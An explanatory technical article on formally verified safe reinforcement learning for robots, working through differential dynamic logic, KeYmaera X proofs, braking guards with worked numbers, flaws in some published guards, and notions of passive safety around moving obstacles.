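# Proving that a robot stays safe while it learns: theorem provers, reinforcement learning and the limits of the guarantee

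## Learning robots, safe exploration and proofs about physical systems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Some of the actions a robot tries will be bad, and a bad action can wreck the robot or injure a person. Since 2018 researchers, at first at Carnegie Mellon University, have worked on preventing this by combining reinforcement learning with theorem proving, in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, proves which actions cannot lead to a collision in that model, and lets the robot try only those actions as it learns. If the model is right, the guarantee holds from the start of training, whatever the robot learns.

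### Learning by trial and error

In a simple example, a wheeled robot carries boxes down a warehouse aisle with a wall at the end. Many times a second, its computer reads the state, here the robot's position and speed, and picks an action, here an acceleration that speeds the robot up or slows it down. The robot moves, the state changes, and the training program computes a reward, such as one point for every metre covered. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and in current work it is often a neural network. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward goes up.

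Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, uses a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the action's immediate reward plus the reward still to come if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor a little below 1. After each step, the program corrects the entry it has just used. Fulton and Platzer (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that no one has to describe the robot's physics for this to work. That is much of the method's appeal, but it is also dangerous, because the table holds no evidence against accelerating towards the wall from two metres away until the robot has done that or something close to it.

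Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat dangerous attempts as a natural consequence of trial and error rather than a defect of one algorithm. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go further, arguing that as long as the robot's dynamics are uncertain, every interaction is exploratory, even those that look routine, and any of them may end in catastrophe.

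The usual way round this is to train in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved policies from simulation onto a humanoid robot and a small drone, with no further training on the hardware. But a simulator helps only as far as it resembles the world, and Ray and colleagues expected that tasks involving people would be too hard to simulate well, so training would have to move onto real machines. Vignola and colleagues have done this on a small scale with a remote-controlled race car, which started from a policy trained on recorded drives and went on learning on the track, around an obstacle made of tyres. Training in simulation also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is safe. Mestres and colleagues note that standard algorithms optimise performance without guaranteeing safety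 during or after training.

Safe exploration is learning in which the robot never reaches a forbidden state, during training as well as afterwards. For the aisle robot, the forbidden states are those in which it has hit the wall. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, that safety during training matters in practice because hardware failures are expensive.

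### Safe on average, safe with high probability, safe in every run

Researchers use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength, and a good deal of confusion comes from this.

Much of the literature means safe on average. The designer assigns a cost to bad events and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay below a limit *d*:

`E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d`

where `c_t` is the cost at step *t* and E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. Suppose a collision costs 1, ends the run, and *d* is 0.1. A robot that hits the wall in one run out of ten then complies. In the race-car experiment the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so a light bump counted for little. Ray and colleagues proposed this kind of constraint as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Brunke and colleagues put it on the lowest of their three levels of safety,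 where a method only encourages the robot to respect its limits.

A stronger claim limits the probability of a collision by guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stays among the safe states for the entire run. This is more demanding than a guarantee for each step. If the robot is safe at each step with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, it stays safe for a thousand steps only about 37 percent of the time. A limit on average cost and a limit on collision probability are also not interchangeable, as Mestres and colleagues stress. If every forbidden step costs 1, an average cost per run below δ implies a collision probability below δ, since any run with a collision costs at least 1. But a collision probability below δ does not imply an average cost below δ. A robot that gets stuck against the wall for fifty steps in one run out of a hundred has a collision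 probability of 0.01 and an average cost of 0.5.

Some guarantees combine high probability with expectation. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode of training. The high probability refers to whether the method's estimate of the dynamics is accurate enough. Even when it is, the limit applies only to the average cost, so the actual cost of an episode can exceed it.

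Theorem provers can be used to prove that no collision occurs in any run the model allows, however unlikely the run. Such a proof needs no probabilities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a similar requirement, a cost limit that must hold with probability 1, but it still assumes a probability for each run. Brunke and colleagues define their highest safety level as constraints that hold at every step up to a fixed horizon, whereas the proofs discussed here cover operation of any length. However, these proofs cover only the behaviour the model allows. If the floor is wet and the real robot brakes worse than the modelled one, the robot may hit the wall even though the theorem is still true.

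Subtracting points for a collision and leaving the rest to the learner delivers none of these claims, for two reasons. The first is that the size of the penalty sets a trade-off, not a level of safety. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a small example in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning. The problem is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, subject to sin *x* ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The answer is *x* = arcsin ε. Suppose a penalty of size *c* replaces the constraint, so that the problem is to minimise cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. For every *c* below 1 the minimum lies at π/2, as if there were no constraint. For every *c* above 1 it lies at 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. No choice of *c* produces the right answer. They concede that a correct coefficient exists in convex problems,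 but one has to know it, and the training of neural networks is rarely convex. Ray and colleagues describe the same dilemma for robots, where a learner ends up unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

The other reason is that the robot can crash before it has learned to avoid the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) argues that a large enough penalty *C* makes the best policy safe. Let ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, let γ be the discount factor, and let a crashed robot stay crashed and lose *C* points at every step. An action that crashes the robot at once earns at most r_max − γC/(1 − γ), while staying safe forever earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). Crashing is therefore worse when *C* exceeds (r_max − r_min)/γ − r_max. But no one can compute the best policy without knowing the dynamics, and a learner that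 does not know them discovers the penalty by incurring it. In a comparison on simulated tasks in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), learners with a penalty kept violating the constraints during training. The same learning algorithm had no violations when a safety layer corrected its actions before they took effect.

### Programs that contain physics

A claim about every run requires an exact description of the possible runs. Describing a robot's runs is awkward because its computer makes decisions at separate moments, while its position and speed change continuously in between. Mathematicians call this combination a hybrid system. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) describes hybrid systems as hybrid programs, written in a small programming language that includes differential equations as instructions.

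| Construct | Notation | Effect | For the aisle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x := e` | gives x the value of e at once | `a := −B`, brake |
| Arbitrary assignment | `x := *` | gives x any real value | `a := *`, any acceleration |
| Test | `?Q` | continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run | `?(v ≤ 2)`, continue only at low speed |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β | brake or accelerate |
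| Sequence | `α; β` | runs α, then β | decide, then move |
| Repetition | `α*` | runs α any number of times, or not at all | one control cycle after another |
| Differential equation with domain | `x′ = f(x) & Q` | changes x continuously, for any length of time, while Q holds | `x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0`, roll forward |

Several of these leave open which branch runs, which value a variable gets or how long a motion lasts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives two uses for this. It can represent what an engineer cannot know, such as the next move of the car in front, and it lets the engineer deliberately leave the robot's own decision open. A learner can then make that decision. For instance, the program `a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)` permits every acceleration within the motor's range without specifying which one to use.

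In dL the safety claim for a robot usually takes this form:

`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

Here *init* describes the permitted starting states, *ctrl* is the controller, *plant* is the physics, and *safe* is the condition to maintain. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, fill in the four parts for a train that must stop before a given point, and their model fits the aisle robot as it stands. With the wall at *e*, braking power *B*, acceleration *A* and at most *T* seconds between decisions, it reads:

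- *init*: `A > 0, B > 0, T > 0` and `x + v²/(2B) ≤ e`
- *ctrl*: `(a := −B) ∪ (?guard; a := A)`
- *plant*: `t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}`
- *safe*: `x ≤ e`

The term `v²/(2B)` is the distance the robot needs to brake to a stop. The guard is an arithmetic condition that allows acceleration only when the robot has enough room to accelerate for one cycle and then stop.

The formula means that if the robot starts with enough room to brake, it will not be past the wall, however many times it decides and moves, whichever permitted action it picks each time, and however long each movement lasts, up to *T* seconds. The square brackets mean "after every run". A run may stop at any instant of any movement, so the formula also covers every moment along the way. A failed test discards the run, so a controller whose tests never pass would be "safe" only because it has no runs. The aisle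 robot avoids this problem because its option to brake doesn't depend on a test.

### Proof, testing and simulation

A theorem prover is a program that builds or checks proofs by applying fixed rules of logic. It has to show that a dL formula is valid, meaning true in every state. There are infinitely many states, one for every combination of real-valued positions and speeds, but a finite proof can cover them all.

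*KeYmaera X* (Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) illustrates a safety proof with a toy example. A car starts with speed *v* ≥ 0 and, in each control cycle, either accelerates at a rate *A* > 0 or coasts. The claim is that it never rolls backwards. The number of cycles is unlimited, so they can't be checked one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every cycle and implies safety. Here the invariant is *v* ≥ 0. It holds at the start by assumption and is itself the safety claim, so it only remains to prove that a single cycle preserves it. A rule of dL splits the cycle into two branches, one for each choice. In the accelerating branch, another rule replaces the differential equation with its solution, a speed of *v* + *At* after *t* seconds, which cannot be negative because *v*, *A* and *t* are not. In the coasting branch,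 the speed does not change. This proves the claim for every nonnegative starting speed and any number of cycles.

In general, the rules break a statement about a large program into statements about its parts, until only real arithmetic remains. Algorithms can decide any question in that arithmetic, though Platzer notes that their running time can grow doubly exponentially as formulas become more complicated. Finding the invariant often takes human insight.

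A simulation, by contrast, follows one run from one starting state, and a test does the same with real hardware. Both can reveal faults, but neither can rule them out when there are infinitely many possible runs. Fulton and Platzer consider testing alone a hopeless way to verify systems in open environments, such as self-driving cars. Platzer illustrates the problem with the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height *H*. Every test that drops a ball will confirm this, but the claim is false as a theorem because it allows the ball to be thrown upward at the start. The proof succeeds only after the engineer adds the missing assumptions, including a starting speed of zero and, to keep the example simple, a bounce that loses no speed. Real balls lose speed when they bounce, so the proof is about the model rather than a real ball.

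Fulton and colleagues built KeYmaera X, the prover used in most of the work on learning robots, so that users need to trust only part of it. Its search procedures can be arbitrarily complex, but only a small core can certify a proof step, so a bug in a search procedure may prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one. The core is short enough for people to inspect by hand, with about 1,700 lines of code in 2015 and about 2,000 now, according to the KeYmaera X website. However, the prover relies on outside tools for arithmetic.

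### From the logic to the learner

Platzer published dL in 2008. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer presented ModelPlex, a method for deriving from a proved model the tests that a robot's computer can run while the robot is moving. KeYmaera X appeared in 2015, and a fuller account of ModelPlex followed in 2016. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer became the first to apply such tests to a learner, a Q-learning program for a simulated car that follows another. They named the approach justified speculative control. Later work extended it to robots whose behaviour departs from the model (2019) and to robots that learn from camera images (2021). In 2025, the adaptive shielding of Feng and colleagues extended it to models with unknown quantities that the robot estimates as it operates.

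## The set of actions that keep a collision avoidable

A moving robot cannot stop at once, so a controller that waits until a collision is imminent has usually waited too long. It has to refuse any action after which braking could no longer prevent the collision, and that may be a second or more before impact. For the aisle robot, these actions can be worked out with school mechanics. The result is a control envelope, a controller model that permits every action that passes its guard and leaves the choice among them open. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) recommends making an envelope as general as possible, because one proof then covers every controller that stays inside it. A learner also needs a range of actions to choose from. An envelope that permitted only full braking would be easy to prove safe, but the robot could not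 make deliveries.

### The guard for one decision

Let *d* be the gap to the wall, *v* the speed, *B* the deceleration the robot can always achieve, and *T* the longest time until the next decision, all in metres and seconds. Braking at *B* stops the robot in *v*/*B* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it travels `v²/(2B)` metres before stopping.

Suppose the computer is considering an acceleration *a*, positive for speeding up and negative for braking. It has to assume that the robot will keep this acceleration for the whole *T* seconds, because it may not get another chance to intervene before then. In that time the robot covers `vT + aT²/2` and reaches the speed `v + aT`. If it then brakes fully, it needs a further `(v + aT)²/(2B)`. The action is acceptable if the two distances together fit into the gap:

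`vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) ≤ d`

For a robot moving at 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s² and at most half a second between decisions, the guard gives these distances:

| Action | Covered in the cycle | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from there | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking (a = −2) | 0.75 m | 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 1.0 m |
| Coasting (a = 0) | 1.0 m | 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Accelerating (a = 1) | 1.125 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.56 m | 2.69 m |

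With a gap of 2.3 m, the robot may coast but may not accelerate at 1 m/s². If its motor can deliver any value in between, it may accelerate at up to about 0.46 m/s². If it coasts for half a second, the gap shrinks to 1.3 m. Coasting again would need 2.0 m, so the guard now forbids it. The robot has to brake, but the learner can still choose any deceleration from 1.29 to 2 m/s². If the learner keeps choosing the weakest braking the guard allows, this range shrinks until only full braking remains.

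For full braking, `a = −B`, so every term containing *T* cancels and the left side of the formula becomes `v²/(2B)`. A robot that has enough room to brake now can therefore always choose full braking, however long its computer takes to make the next decision. The robot can use full braking as a fallback when the guard rejects every other action.

### Why "no collision yet" is not enough

The proof for unlimited running time needs a loop invariant. Sometimes the safety condition itself can serve as the invariant, as it did for the car that never rolls backwards. In another example, from Prebet and colleagues, a car's controller sets the velocity directly, with immediate effect, and has to keep the position *p* above zero. The guard is `p + Tv > 0` and the invariant is `p > 0`, together with `T > 0`. Since the car has no momentum, the controller can keep it safe from any positive position by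 choosing a velocity of zero.

The aisle robot does have momentum. Ten centimetres from the wall at 2 m/s, it has not collided with anything, so `d ≥ 0` is true. But it needs a metre to stop. The condition `d ≥ 0` therefore does not survive the next cycle, and the invariant has to exclude such doomed states as well:

`v²/(2B) ≤ d`

With the same brakes and a gap of 2.3 m, this allows speeds up to about 3.0 m/s. Above that speed the robot will hit the wall whatever it does.

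The guard follows from requiring the invariant to hold again after *T* seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to `d − vT − aT²/2` and the speed is `v + aT`. Putting these values into the invariant and rearranging gives the guard. Feng and colleagues derive the guard of a more complicated train controller in the same way.

The starting condition is the same formula. Assuming this excludes only cases in which no guarantee is possible, because a robot that starts too fast and too close will crash under any controller.

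### The proof in three steps

The simplest version of the proof is for the model in which the aisle robot can either brake fully or accelerate at a fixed rate *A*. Braking is always allowed, but accelerating is allowed only when a guard condition holds.

The invariant holds initially because the starting condition includes it. It also implies safety, because `v²/(2B)` is never negative, so *d* is never negative either.

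Most of the work is showing that one cycle preserves the invariant. The proof starts from an arbitrary state in which the invariant holds and shows that it still holds after the robot decides and moves once. The movement may last any time *t* from 0 to *T*, so the proof has to cover every such *t*.

If the robot brakes for time `t`, the gap `d` shrinks by `vt − Bt²/2`. The new braking distance is `(v − Bt)²/(2B)`, which expands to `v²/(2B) − (vt − Bt²/2)`, so the braking distance shrinks by the same amount as the gap. The margin between them, `d − v²/(2B)`, therefore stays constant. Braking needs no guard because it cannot make a nonnegative margin negative.

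If the robot accelerates at a rate *a*, the gap it needs, measured from where it started the cycle, is

`s(t) = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2B)`

The invariant holds at time *t* exactly when `s(t) ≤ d`. The guard checks only `s(T)`, although the cycle may end sooner. This check is enough because *s* changes at the rate `(v + at)(1 + a/B)`. When *a* is positive, both factors are positive or zero, so *s* never decreases and is largest at *T*. This completes the third step. Since the invariant holds at the start and each cycle preserves it, it holds after any number of cycles.

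The three steps would also succeed for a controller that permits no action. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues separately require a proof that some action is available in every state satisfying the invariant. In dL they write this as `Inv → ⟨ctrl⟩ true`, where the angle brackets mean "there is a run".

### When the differential equations have no usable solution

The argument so far used solutions of the differential equations, which give position and speed at time *t*. Feng and colleagues note that if every equation has a polynomial solution and the model contains no unknown functions, an algorithm can in principle settle all the proof obligations.

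Many physical models are harder to solve. In one of the train models of Feng and colleagues, the track has an unknown slope, which adds an acceleration *f*(*x*) that depends on the position *x*. Nobody can solve `v′ = a + f(x)` without knowing *f*. For such cases, dL has a rule that uses rates of change instead of solutions. A quantity stays at or above zero while the system follows the equations if it starts there and its rate of change, calculated from the equations, is never negative.

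On level ground, for example, we can use the rule to show that the margin `d − v²/(2B)` stays constant during full braking. The gap `d` changes at the rate −*v*. Since `v′ = −B`, the braking distance `v²/(2B)` changes at the rate `v·v′/B`, which is also −*v*. The margin's rate of change is therefore zero. The earlier calculation gave the same result, but this proof does not require solving the differential equations.

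For the slope, suppose *f*(*x*) never exceeds a known limit *F* smaller than *B*. Full braking then slows the robot at a rate of at least `B − F`, so the relevant margin is `d − v²/(2(B − F))`. Under full braking, this margin changes at the rate `v(F − f(x))/(B − F)`. Since *v* is not negative and *f*(*x*) is at most *F*, the margin never shrinks, whatever the shape of the floor.

For the accelerating branch, the proof first shows that the speed after *t* seconds is at most `v + (A + F)t`, then uses that to show that the distance covered is at most `vt + (A + F)t²/2`. These bounds replace the exact values in the guard, so the robot has to keep a larger gap than it would if the slope of the floor were known.

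The hard part is choosing which quantity's rate of change to check. The rule fails for the gap *d*, even when the robot is safe, because *d* shrinks at the rate *v* whenever the robot moves. Such a failure shows only that the quantity was a poor choice, and the person doing the proof has to think of a better one.

### Light braking that ends within the cycle

A learning robot usually picks its acceleration from a continuous range, but the current guard does not work if *a* can be anything between −*B* and *A*. The third step of the proof fails because the needed gap *s* changes at the rate `(v + at)(1 + a/B)`, which is certain to be nonnegative only while `v + at` is. If the robot brakes lightly and stops before *T*, the value of *s* at *T* is no longer its largest.

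Take a robot moving at 1 m/s, with full braking of 4 m/s², up to 2 seconds between decisions, and a gap of 0.2 m. Its policy proposes to brake at 1 m/s². The guard gives

`1·2 − 1·2²/2 + (1 − 1·2)²/(2·4) = 0.125`

which is below 0.2, so the action passes. In reality the robot needs one second and half a metre to come to rest. It hits the wall after about 0.23 seconds, still moving at 0.77 m/s. Full braking would have stopped it in 0.125 m.

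The error comes from calculating past the moment when the robot stops. In the formula, the robot rolls forward half a metre, then rolls back to where it started, and after 2 seconds has a speed of −1 m/s. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the formula adds the distance needed to brake from 1 m/s forwards. A real robot that has braked to a standstill stays where it is, and so does the robot in the model, because the model's differential equation runs only while `v ≥ 0`. With 4 seconds between decisions, the guard would give −2.875 m and so allow light braking at any gap.

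A little algebra shows how general the problem is. Write *b* for the strength of the braking, so that `a = −b`. If the robot stops within the cycle, it really needs `v²/(2b)`. This exceeds the guard's figure by

`(1 − b/B)(v − bT)²/(2b)`

The excess is zero if the robot brakes fully or stops exactly at *T*. It is positive in every other case where the robot brakes to a stop within the cycle. The one-line guard is therefore sound for a robot that either accelerates or brakes fully, but too lenient for one that may also brake lightly.

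Two papers on learning robots nevertheless print the one-line guard for continuous actions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) introduces dL with the example of a point that moves along a line and must avoid an obstacle. The point may choose any acceleration from −*B* to *A*, and its guard is the one-line guard in expanded form, with an allowance for perception error. The preprint also reverses the sign of the gap. The point moves towards larger values of *x*, but the model measures the gap as `x − o`, where *o* is the obstacle's position, so a positive gap means that the point has already passed the obstacle and is moving away from it. The printed theorem is true, but only trivially, because a point moving away from an obstacle does not hit it. If the gap is corrected to `o − x`, light braking is a counterexample to the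 theorem.

The other case is a train controller that Feng and colleagues use to explain how a guard can contain unknown quantities. The controller selects a commanded acceleration from a range, and the actual acceleration depends on it through an unknown linear relation. If the two accelerations are equal and this is known exactly, the guard reduces to the one-line guard and fails on the same numbers. The version published in April 2025 still contains this guard. Their experiments do not depend on this controller, however. Both train experiments allow only accelerating or full braking, where the guard is sound, and the other two experiments, with a river crossing and an aircraft, use different conditions.

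Prebet and colleagues avoid the mistake by distinguishing three cases. They treat a car behind another moving car, but for a fixed obstacle their condition comes down to this:

| Proposed acceleration | Condition |
|---|---|
| `a ≤ −B` | `v²/(2B) ≤ d` |
| `a > −B`, and the robot stops within *T* (`v + aT < 0`) | `v²/(−2a) ≤ d` |
| `a > −B`, and the robot is not yet past its stopping time at *T* (`v + aT ≥ 0`) | `vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) ≤ d` |

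The top row covers a car that is braking harder than the guaranteed strength *B*. The condition still assumes no more than *B*, because the extra braking may not last. The middle row is the repair, and it covers a robot that will stop by itself within the cycle. Such a robot needs room for exactly that stop, and *s* grows until it comes to rest, so the check again covers the worst moment. In the example, the condition requires 0.5 m and rejects the action. The one-line guard would have allowed every braking strength from 4 m/s² down to about 0.95 m/s², while the repaired guard allows them only down to 2.5 m/s².

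With the faulty guard, if the invariant holds when a cycle begins, the robot can overshoot the obstacle in that cycle by at most `BT²/8`. This is about 6 cm for the robot in the first table. If the same robot made decisions twenty times a second, the overshoot would be less than a millimetre, and any ordinary safety distance would mask it. Simulations with short cycles would also be unlikely to reveal the fault. A proof attempt in KeYmaera X would reveal it, because the arithmetic left at the end is false and cannot be proved.

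### One proof for every speed, brake and reaction time

The proof holds for any values of *v*, *d*, *A*, *B* and *T* that satisfy the stated assumptions, so the theorem covers all robots of this type. Prebet and colleagues likewise verify their highway model for arbitrary parameters. When the controller runs, its computer puts the current speed and gap, along with the robot's constants, into a formula that needs no further proof.

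Suppose a warehouse operator loads the robot with heavier boxes and its guaranteed braking falls from 2 to 1.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, coasting for one cycle now requires a gap of 2.33 m instead of 2.0 m, so the robot is no longer allowed to coast with a gap of 2.3 m. Someone has to enter the new braking value but doesn't have to redo the proof. Methods that compute a numerical table of safe actions need a new table for each set of parameters, or one large table that covers them all. Feng and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle when a robot might face many different environments.

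The formula also shows that a faster computer would allow the learner more actions without any change to the motor or brakes. If the original robot's computer decided every quarter of a second, accelerating at 1 m/s² would need a gap of only 1.80 m, compared with 2.69 m before, so the guard would permit the action it forbade at 2.3 m.

Prebet and colleagues assume only that the car decides at least once every *T* seconds, so the time between decisions can vary. In their model, the other car can change its acceleration between two of the first car's decisions, so the invariant also has to hold partway through a cycle. They obtain it from the guard by replacing *T* with the time left until the next decision is due. If *T* is 0.5 seconds and the last decision was 0.2 seconds ago, the time left is 0.3 seconds.

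The braking strength can also vary, as long as it never falls below a fixed minimum *B*. At 2 m/s with a gap of 1.1 m and braking of 2 m/s², the robot can stop in 1.0 m, so the invariant holds. If it then rolls onto a wet patch where it can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 m and can no longer avoid the collision. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the robot can brake at *B* or more for the whole run. An engineer who expects wet patches has to set *B* to 1.5 m/s² from the beginning, which makes the robot more cautious on the dry floor too. An increase in braking strength does no harm. Feng and colleagues let a robot replace a cautious estimate with a better one while it operates, but they require a proof that better information can never make a state that satisfied the invariant violate it.

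### Who finds the guard

The aisle robot's invariant takes only a few lines of mechanics to find, but most systems need an expert to find the invariant and a theorem prover to check it. Feng and colleagues build their method on this division of labour. Their four case studies produced 32 proof obligations, and KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, such as a hint about which value to use in one place. The other five needed substantial guidance, but the researchers estimate that an experienced user can prove each in under an hour. Rechecking all the finished proofs takes about two minutes on a laptop.

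These figures are encouraging, but they come from people who know the prover unusually well, and they exclude the time spent devising the model and its invariant. Feng and colleagues call this kind of modelling and proving a nontrivial skill. One of their difficult obligations concerned the train on a track of unknown slope. The crude invariant described earlier assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere. They found a better one by first using the crude invariant to limit how far the train could travel while braking. If the slope cannot change faster than a known rate, it cannot become much steeper within that distance, so the train needs less distance to stop than first estimated. Coming up with this argument is harder than checking it with a prover.

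The arithmetic at the end of a proof can also require human help. The general decision procedure in KeYmaera X works poorly on long formulas with many variables, so users often have to simplify a problem first by dropping irrelevant assumptions or splitting it into cases. The three-case guard for braking makes the arithmetic harder than the one-line guard does, because each case adds its own inequalities.

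CESAR, an algorithm that Aditi Kabra, Jonathan Laurent, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer presented in 2024, automates part of the search. The engineer supplies a model with the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety condition, but leaves blanks for the invariant and the guards. The algorithm looks for formulas to fill the blanks. It aims for the most permissive ones, because a rule such as "never accelerate" would be correct but useless.

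CESAR models the problem as a game. The controller picks the actions, while an opponent decides how long each movement lasts and tries to cause a collision. The algorithm begins with states from which the controller can win by keeping to one action forever. For the aisle robot, that action is full braking, and the states are those with `v²/(2B) ≤ d`, the invariant derived by hand above. The robot may accelerate from any state where doing so for up to *T* seconds cannot take it out of this set. Where no single action is enough, the algorithm can analyze plans that switch between actions a limited number of times.

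Such a tool would have removed the need to guess a guard for light braking. It would not have caught the reversed sign in the example of Hunt and colleagues, because a model in which the robot drives away from the obstacle is still valid, and the guards are correct for that model. The engineer still has to make sure that the equations describe the intended robot.

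## What counts as collision-free among moving obstacles

A wall never moves, so the robot is responsible for every collision with it. A person can walk into the robot while it stands still, and no controller can prevent that. A provable claim therefore has to restrict what people may do or count fewer collisions as the robot's failures. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) mainly takes the second option. It lets obstacles move in any way below a known top speed, and proves that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) adds proofs for robots with a limited field of view and for reaching a goal.

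### Four definitions of safety

The robot in these papers drives forward on a flat floor along circular arcs, some of them nearly straight. The model treats the robot as a point and enlarges every obstacle by the robot's shape to compensate. As before, *v* is the robot's speed, *A* its maximum acceleration, *B* its guaranteed braking and *T* the longest time between decisions. An obstacle may change speed and direction at any instant, but never moves faster than *V*.

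Two quantities recur in the guards, although static safety needs only the first. The first is the distance the aisle robot needed before it could accelerate, and the second is the time it takes to accelerate for one cycle and then brake to a standstill:

`S = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)`

`t_stop = T + (v + AT)/B`

In the table, *dist* is the distance between robot and obstacle, and the arrow means "implies".

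| Notion | What the proof establishes | Assumption about obstacles | Gap the robot must exceed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | `dist > 0` | They never move | `S` |
| Passive safety | `v ≠ 0 → dist > 0` | Top speed *V* | `S + V·t_stop` |
| Passive friendly safety | `v ≠ 0 → dist > τV + V²/(2B_o)`, and an obstacle with that much room can stop | Top speed *V*, braking of at least *B_o*, reaction time of at most *τ* | `S + V·t_stop + τV + V²/(2B_o)` |
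| Passive orientation safety | `v ≠ 0 → (dist > 0 or (hidden and β < γ))` | Top speed *V* | `S + V·t_stop` for visible obstacles, and `γr > S` |

Static safety extends the aisle robot's guarantee to two dimensions. The guard stays the same because an arc never takes the robot farther from its starting point than a straight line of the same length. To keep the arithmetic simple, the guard uses the larger of the north–south and east–west gaps instead of the true distance. This makes the robot more cautious, since a person 1.4 m away on the diagonal counts as only 1 m away.

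Passive safety requires only that the robot touches nothing while it is moving. An obstacle can keep approaching until the robot has stopped, so the guard adds the distance `V·t_stop`. If everyone in the warehouse followed this rule, there would be no collisions, since a collision requires at least one party to be moving.

However, a passively safe robot may stop in front of an oncoming forklift when the driver no longer has room to brake. The 2013 paper calls this going "kamikaze". Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave the driver enough room to react and stop. Both this definition and passive safety go back to a 2009 paper by Kristijan Maček and colleagues. The proof shows that the robot always leaves this room, and that some run of the obstacle's own model ends with the obstacle at rest and no collision. The obstacle keeps its direction in this run, so the robot cannot rely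 on the driver to swerve. The obstacle's model as printed in 2017 does not limit how hard the obstacle may brake, so a forklift that stopped almost instantly would also satisfy the formula. However, the proof itself measures the obstacle's progress under braking at *B_o*, which is the case that matters.

Passive orientation safety applies to a robot that sees only a sector of width *γ* (in radians) in front of it. Under plain passive safety, the robot may have to brake because a worker is walking close behind it, even though driving on would increase the distance. The orientation version makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it could see when it chose its current arc. In the table, *hidden* means the robot could not see the obstacle then, *r* is the radius of the arc, and *β* is the angle the robot has covered along it. A point at angle *β* along the arc lies at an angle of *β*/2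 from the robot's original heading, so the arc leaves the field of view when *β* reaches *γ*. The condition `γr > S` ensures the robot can stop before then.

The stronger notions also require longer proofs. KeYmaera X used about 30,000 internal steps to prove static safety, 52,000 for passive safety, 69,000 for passive friendly safety and 174,000 for passive orientation safety. The last proof took about 17 minutes on an ordinary computer.

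### What the stronger notions cost in distance

Take the robot from the previous section, moving at 2 m/s with braking of 2 m/s² and half a second between decisions. Suppose that people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, react within half a second and slow down at 1.5 m/s² or more. A person then needs 1.5 m to stop. The robot needs these gaps:

| Action | Static | Passive | Passive friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
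| Full braking | 1.0 m | 2.5 m | 4.0 m |
| Coasting | 2.0 m | 4.25 m | 5.75 m |
| Accelerating at 1 m/s² | 2.69 m | 5.31 m | 6.81 m |

The robot may brake at any time, so the first row gives the gap that the invariant maintains while the robot drives. Moving from static to passive safety nearly doubles the gap needed to accelerate, and friendliness adds another 1.5 m. With faster traffic, friendliness adds more than the move from static to passive safety does. If the obstacle is a forklift that reaches 4 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², with a driver who reacts within a second, the robot needs a gap of 9.69 m to accelerate under passive safety and 17.69 m under passive friendly safety.

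In a table in the preprint of the second paper, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) list the same minimum distances for passive safety as for static safety, omitting the extra distance needed when obstacles move. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and 0.05 seconds between decisions, the table gives 0.61 m, but their formula gives 1.70 m. The theorem is unaffected, but an engineer who used the table's number would lose the guarantee.

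A robot that must assume everything can move as fast as a forklift will stay farther from the shelves than necessary. The 2017 article therefore includes a proof for any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed. Our robot can then accelerate when it is 3 m from a shelf, but it must be more than 5.31 m from a person to do so. This proof exists only in the older prover KeYmaera, because it uses an extension of the logic that KeYmaera X did not yet support.

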